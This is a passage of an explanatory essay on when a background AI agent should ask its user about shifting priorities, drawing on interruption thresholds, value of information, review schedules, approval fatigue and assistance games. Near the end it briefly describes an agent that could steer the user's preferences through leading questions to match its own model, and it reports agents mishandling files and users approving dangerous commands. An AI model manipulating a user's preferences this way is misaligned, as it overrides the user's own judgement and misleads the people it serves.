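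For that comparison, the agent needs data from before it began to act. It could spend its first two weeks only watching. At 20 tasks a week, its estimate of Mara's share for grants would then have a standard error of about 0.08, but this baseline would go out of date as her work changed. The agent could also leave one randomly chosen kind of task alone from the start. This would keep providing fresh evidence, but Mara would get no help with those tasks while the comparison lasted.

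## When should the agent ask the user, and how?

A holdout can take weeks to settle something that Mara could answer in seconds, if the agent asks at a good moment and she gives the question some thought. But questions use up her attention, and an agent that asks too many will soon get careless answers.

### The cost of staying silent

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for the basic decision of when to ask the user. Horvitz developed it for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a person had open and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked, or prepared an appointment without asking.

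Let p be the probability that the user's priorities have changed. B is the net benefit of asking if they have, C is the cost of a needless interruption, and S is the cost of staying silent when the agent should have asked. Written in these terms, Horvitz's comparison of expected utilities tells the agent to ask if

p·B − (1 − p)·C > −p·S

or, rearranged, if p is greater than C/(B + C + S).

Suppose the agent estimates a 10% chance, p, that hiring has overtaken grants. Answering takes Mara two minutes. If her priorities have changed, asking saves her 12 minutes by correcting the queue, so B is 10, while silence loses her 20 minutes sorting through unwanted grant work. Asking changes her time by an average of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 minutes, which is better than the −0.1 × 20 = −2 minutes from silence. Asking is the better choice whenever p is above 2/32, or about 6%. An agent that ignored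 the time lost through silence would wait until p reached 17%.

Horvitz adds a second threshold, above which the system should act without asking. If moving hiring to the top gains 12 minutes when it is right and loses 20 when it is wrong, the agent should ask when p is between 6% and 90%, and make the change without asking when p is above 90%.

The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. If Mara is absorbed in a budget and the question breaks her concentration for eight minutes, B falls to 4 and the lower threshold rises to 25%. Horvitz found that people took longer to accept scheduling help when they were reading a longer message, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. A background agent can usually save its question for the morning summary, unless a deadline comes first. It also needs a limit on questions, because the rule applies to each one separately and could allow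 too many. Gumbo's developers ran into this problem and capped its suggestions at one a minute.

A more serious weakness of the rule for drift is that p comes from the user model itself. The agent that counted its own notes as evidence became 98% confident in its guess about grants. That leaves p at 2%, below the threshold, so it would never ask. Self-reinforcing beliefs therefore need review no matter how confident the agent is.

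### Counting the later uses of an answer

An agent can also ask too little because it considers only the current task. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent that doesn't know which seat its user likes. Asking carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. Asking is a net loss of 0.10 on any single booking, so an agent that considers only the current task never asks, however many flights it books. Over four bookings, the answer adds 0.20, so asking once gives a net gain of 0.05.

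Decision theorists call the expected improvement from an answer its value of information. Wang and colleagues add up this value across future tasks:

value of asking = expected total gain over future tasks − cost of asking

The burden of asking includes the user's effort and the risk of disclosing something private. If the answer brings the same gain on every relevant task, asking is worthwhile once the expected number of uses exceeds the burden divided by the gain per task. That ratio is three in the example.

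The APA system starts by listing up to ten things it doesn't know about the user. A language model predicts how often each kind of task will come up. The system then works through sample tasks with and without each possible answer to see how much the answer would improve its choices. It weights that improvement by how often it expects to use the answer, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the questions with the most value relative to that penalty, up to a limit for each interaction.

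Wang and colleagues tested APA on 180 simulated users over ten tasks, such as booking hotels and arranging meetings. Net benefit in the table is the total quality of the agent's choices minus a penalty for its questions.

| Policy | Questions per user | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 |
| Value only the present task | 2.0 | 6.66 |
| APA | 3.7 | 6.76 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 4.92 |
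| Perfect foresight | 2.1 | 7.06 |

Asking everything was worse than asking nothing. APA's lead over the present-task rule was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.06 after correction for multiple tests). The lead grew with the number of tasks, from about zero for one to 0.175 for twenty.

Over twenty tasks, about a third of the preferences worth learning (198 of 576) were worth asking about only because the answer could be reused. The present-task rule learned 10 of these and APA learned 159. The policy with perfect foresight learned only 89, which suggests that APA asked too much. That policy also never needed to ask about these preferences before the first task that used the answer, so an agent can often wait until the subject comes up. Replacing APA's forecast of future tasks with equal weights made no measurable difference, so the test gives no evidence that predicting a user's future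 tasks helps.

The simulated users never changed their minds, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real answers can go out of date. Suppose Mara's agent uses an answer once every four weeks, and the answer has a 5% chance of going out of date each week. It lasts 20 weeks on average, long enough for five uses. Those uses are worth 0.25 in total, more than the 0.15 penalty for asking. If the weekly chance is 20%, the answer lasts about five weeks and is worth only 0.06.

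### How often to hold a review

The lifetime of an answer also determines how often the agent should ask again. Suppose Mara's priorities change at a rate of r a week, an out-of-date user model costs her L minutes a week, and a review takes c minutes. If the agent holds a review every T weeks, there are two costs:

- The reviews themselves take c/T minutes a week.
- A change occurs in any one interval with a probability of about rT, and on average the agent misses it for half the interval. The expected loss is rT × L × T/2 per interval, or rLT/2 minutes a week.

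The total, c/T + rLT/2, is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(rL))

With c = 5 minutes, r = 0.05 and L = 20 minutes, the best interval is √10 weeks, or about three weeks. Mara then spends about 1.6 minutes a week on reviews and loses another 1.6 to changes the agent hasn't yet noticed. This r roughly matches the survey behind HorizonBench, in which a preference that people expected an event to affect changed a lot in about 8% of fortnightly events. The values of c and L are guesses, but the total time isn't very sensitive to errors in them. Reviewing half as often as the formula recommends increases it by only 25%.

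The formula assumes that changes arrive at a steady, fairly low rate, that the weekly loss stays constant, and that every review finds and corrects whatever has changed. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If each review catches a change only half the time, the best interval falls to 1.8 weeks and the total loss, counting the reviews themselves, rises by 73%. The weekly loss may also grow with time, as the agent commits Mara to more grant work, which is another reason for shorter intervals.

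In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied a similar trade-off in tasks that take an agent 10 to 30 minutes. In a preliminary study, seven of eight people disliked checking the agent's work only at the end. Six said that being able to take control at any time still left them unsure when to look. Zhou and colleagues then built a model that places checks where they minimise the user's expected total time. In a study of 48 people, these checks reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. The study is a good argument for scheduling checks on the user's behalf, but it doesn't validate the three-week figure, because the checks caught the agent's mistakes in carrying out a known task.

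The agent could also review Mara's priorities after notable events in her work, such as a deadline or a resignation. Suppose such an event happens every two weeks, and half of her changes in priority follow one. If the agent catches those changes by asking a question after each event, it needs the fixed reviews only to find the other half, and the best interval between them lengthens to 4.5 weeks.

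| Plan | Total cost to Mara, minutes a week |
|---|---|
| Fixed five-minute reviews only | 3.2 |
| One-minute question after each event, plus fixed reviews | 2.7 |
| Five-minute review after each event, plus fixed reviews | 4.7 |

Questions after events should be short, because most events don't change priorities. A change detector can also prompt a question, but it will miss a change if the agent's own work is keeping Mara's behaviour steady. Mara can't reliably set an end date either, since people tend to be poor at predicting how they will change. The agent still needs the fixed review to catch changes the triggers miss.

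### Answers that depend on the question

Even a well-timed question may not uncover a settled priority. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the method of asking affects the result. In the best-known experiments, people chose between a bet with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a low chance of a bigger prize. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, apparently because naming a price drew their attention to the size of the prize. Mara might likewise put hiring first if the agent asks what matters most, but grants first if it asks how many hours each deserves.

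When two methods of learning a user's priorities disagree, neither answer is automatically the true one. The agent can at least ask about the decision it has to make. If it needs to know which email to answer first, it should ask about that rather than about the user's general values.

Asking people for their reasons seems to work less well. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, 50 people made 750 choices between pairs of emails, based on which they would rather have an AI system draft. Afterwards they ranked urgency as the most important of four factors, but urgency had no overall relationship with their choices, which depended mostly on how much effort the email would take to write. Predictions based on the stated rankings were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights taken from the choices. The differences are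 modest, and people ranked effort almost as high as urgency. The study shows only that people explain what they want poorly, not that they misreport it. It suggests that Mara's agent should offer her concrete choices and work out the weights itself.

An agent can also influence the user's answer by showing its current belief first. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to the first value they see. If the review opens with "Grants: first priority", Mara may make only small changes to the list, even if she would have written a different one from scratch.

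*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inferred how 20 people communicate from their meetings and chats at work. Participants rated themselves on the same questions before seeing the system's ratings, which is better than the reverse order. They then compared the two sets side by side, with large disagreements marked in red and excerpts from their own conversations as evidence. The excerpts helped them find places where the system had misjudged them, and some people also revised their self-ratings.

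Those revisions are hard to interpret because a participant may have corrected a mistake, for example after learning from a transcript that they interrupt a lot, or may have been anchored by a confident-looking score. Participants rated themselves first, so their original answers can still be compared with the revised ones. An agent should keep both of Mara's answers too, and give more weight to the first if she can't say what changed her mind.

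### Approval by habit

People also stop reading questions they see too often. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they get from AI agents, and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. These are self-reports, so the real share of careless approvals may be higher. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, and to let users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If Mara turns down a grant draft, the agent should find out whether she dislikes the draft or wants no more grant work.

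Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, but when Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result.

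The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but the contrast suggests that people think harder about a proposal for upcoming work than about another yes-or-no prompt. A review of priorities should therefore resemble a plan.

Some prompts also give users too little information to judge the proposed action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. A prompt such as "Update priority weights?" would have the same problem, because Mara needs to know which emails will move.

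Standing rules may not spare users from repeated questions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested such rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. Salerno and colleagues report that participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide at the moment of action. Their rules blocked less overreach than either individual approvals or automated review. Mara may have the same trouble writing rules about her priorities in advance.

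### Memory pages and restated preferences

Letting users inspect the agent's memory demands even less of them than sending prompts, but it works only if they look. Most of the entries would be unfamiliar to them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 96% of ChatGPT's memory entries were created without a direct command from the user, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found much the same in 7,051 memory updates. OpenAI's newer Dreaming system depends even less on user requests.

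*What should AI forget?* (2026) notes that users often don't fully know what a system remembers or how this affects its behaviour, and that they have to repair its memory one entry at a time. Nest thermostat owners had a much shorter list to check, and many stopped looking at it. People also want different kinds of control. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, one participant wanted the system to ask before using a memory, while another wanted to mark memories as outdated or wrong. If the agent brings Mara the few entries that currently affect its decisions, she can mark the outdated or wrong ones without having to open a settings page.

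The agent then has to use her answers in its later work. Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026), in *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, tested agents that write down a user's preferences after each session and read them before the next. These were style preferences, such as getting several options or a summary at the end. Simulated users solved problems with an agent over 20 sessions and corrected it whenever it ignored a preference. With the largest Llama model in the test, memory raised the share of correct solutions from 42% to 46% and cut corrections from about three per session to two, so users still had to repeat themselves. The agent improved fastest in the first five sessions.

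Mehri and colleagues also ran a study with 19 people, who worked through three sessions with each kind of agent. By the third coding session, conversations took a median of six turns with memory and ten without. But participants remarked that preferences the agent had learned earlier worked less well than ones they restated during the session. The study didn't measure this difference, and participants were acting out assigned preferences that never changed, so the agents never had to discard an old one. Still, the remark suggests a simple precaution. After a review, Mara's agent should place her latest answer, in her own words, at the start of every run, so that it doesn't have to find the answer through a memory search.

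### Uncertainty as a reason to ask

Under the interruption rule, asking is one more option for the agent to evaluate, while assistance games build the reason to ask into the agent's goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In them, a person and a machine share a payoff that depends on the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities by observing what the person does.

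Suppose the right task is worth 10 to Mara, the wrong one is worth nothing, and asking a question subtracts 1. If the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that hiring comes first, it can expect 6 from acting on its best guess and 9 from asking first. At 95%, it can expect 9.5 from guessing, so it should go ahead without asking. An agent that is certain gains nothing from any answer. Because Mara shares the payoff, she also has a reason to teach the agent. She might sort a few tasks by hand, even though delegating them would be faster, because her example will improve the agent's later work.

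The basic game assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed, so the agent is slow to adapt when they change. Suppose the agent starts with even odds on whether Mara puts grants or hiring first, and assumes that each of her answers is right 90% of the time. After she puts grants first three times in January, the odds in favour of grants are 9³, or 729 to 1. In April her priorities change, and she answers that hiring comes first. The odds fall only to 81 to 1, so the agent treats her correct answer as a mistake.

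Now suppose the agent allows a 5% chance each week that the order has reversed. After 12 weeks without further evidence, its confidence that grants come first has fallen to 64%. If the user then gives the same answer, the agent becomes 83% confident that hiring comes first. Allowing for change also keeps the agent uncertain enough to go on asking.

But an agent that models changing preferences may find that it can gain by causing the changes, as in the two-week example where grant work earned the higher total. It could easily do this by asking a leading question, so developers should not reward the agent for answers that match its user model. Constructed preferences cause a further problem, because the game treats Mara's answer as evidence of a preference she already had. If the question helped create the preference, the agent will be too confident in what it has learned.

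### A five-minute review for Mara

The following design applies these findings to Mara's case, but nobody has tested it as a whole. The agent offers the review every three weeks, at a natural break such as the start of her Monday summary.

| Minute | What Mara does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ranks her current duties by which should get a free morning this week. The agent lists them in random order, leaves space for new ones and hides its own ranking. | Anchoring |
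| 2 | Decides two realistic conflicts, such as whether the agent should first draft a reply to a job candidate or to a funder. | Answers too general to act on |
| 3 | Sees the two biggest differences between her answers and the user model, with the dates of the evidence and who began each piece of work. | Self-reinforcing beliefs |
| 4 | Marks each difference as lasting, temporary until a given date, or undecided. | Exceptions that look like changes |
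| 5 | Edits, accepts or rejects a short plan of what the agent will start, stop and leave alone. The plan includes any deadline before the next review. | Approval by habit |

In mid-April, Mara ranks hiring first. The agent shows her that it has ranked grants first since January, and that she began only two of the 24 pieces of grant work in last month's log. She marks the change as lasting until she fills the post. For the next three weeks, the agent plans to draft replies to candidates first and stop searching for new funding calls. She is undecided about her certification, so the agent keeps her study evenings free. On 28 April, two days before exam registration closes, it will ask whether she wants to register, let the deadline pass, or talk it over with someone first.

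If Mara skips the review, the agent should record that she didn't answer, not that she agreed. It can keep her queue as it is, but it should hold back new grant work she hasn't requested and put one question from the review in her next summary. If she accepts three plans in a row within a few seconds of opening each one, the agent shouldn't count those approvals as evidence of her priorities. It should shorten the review or ask about different conflicts.
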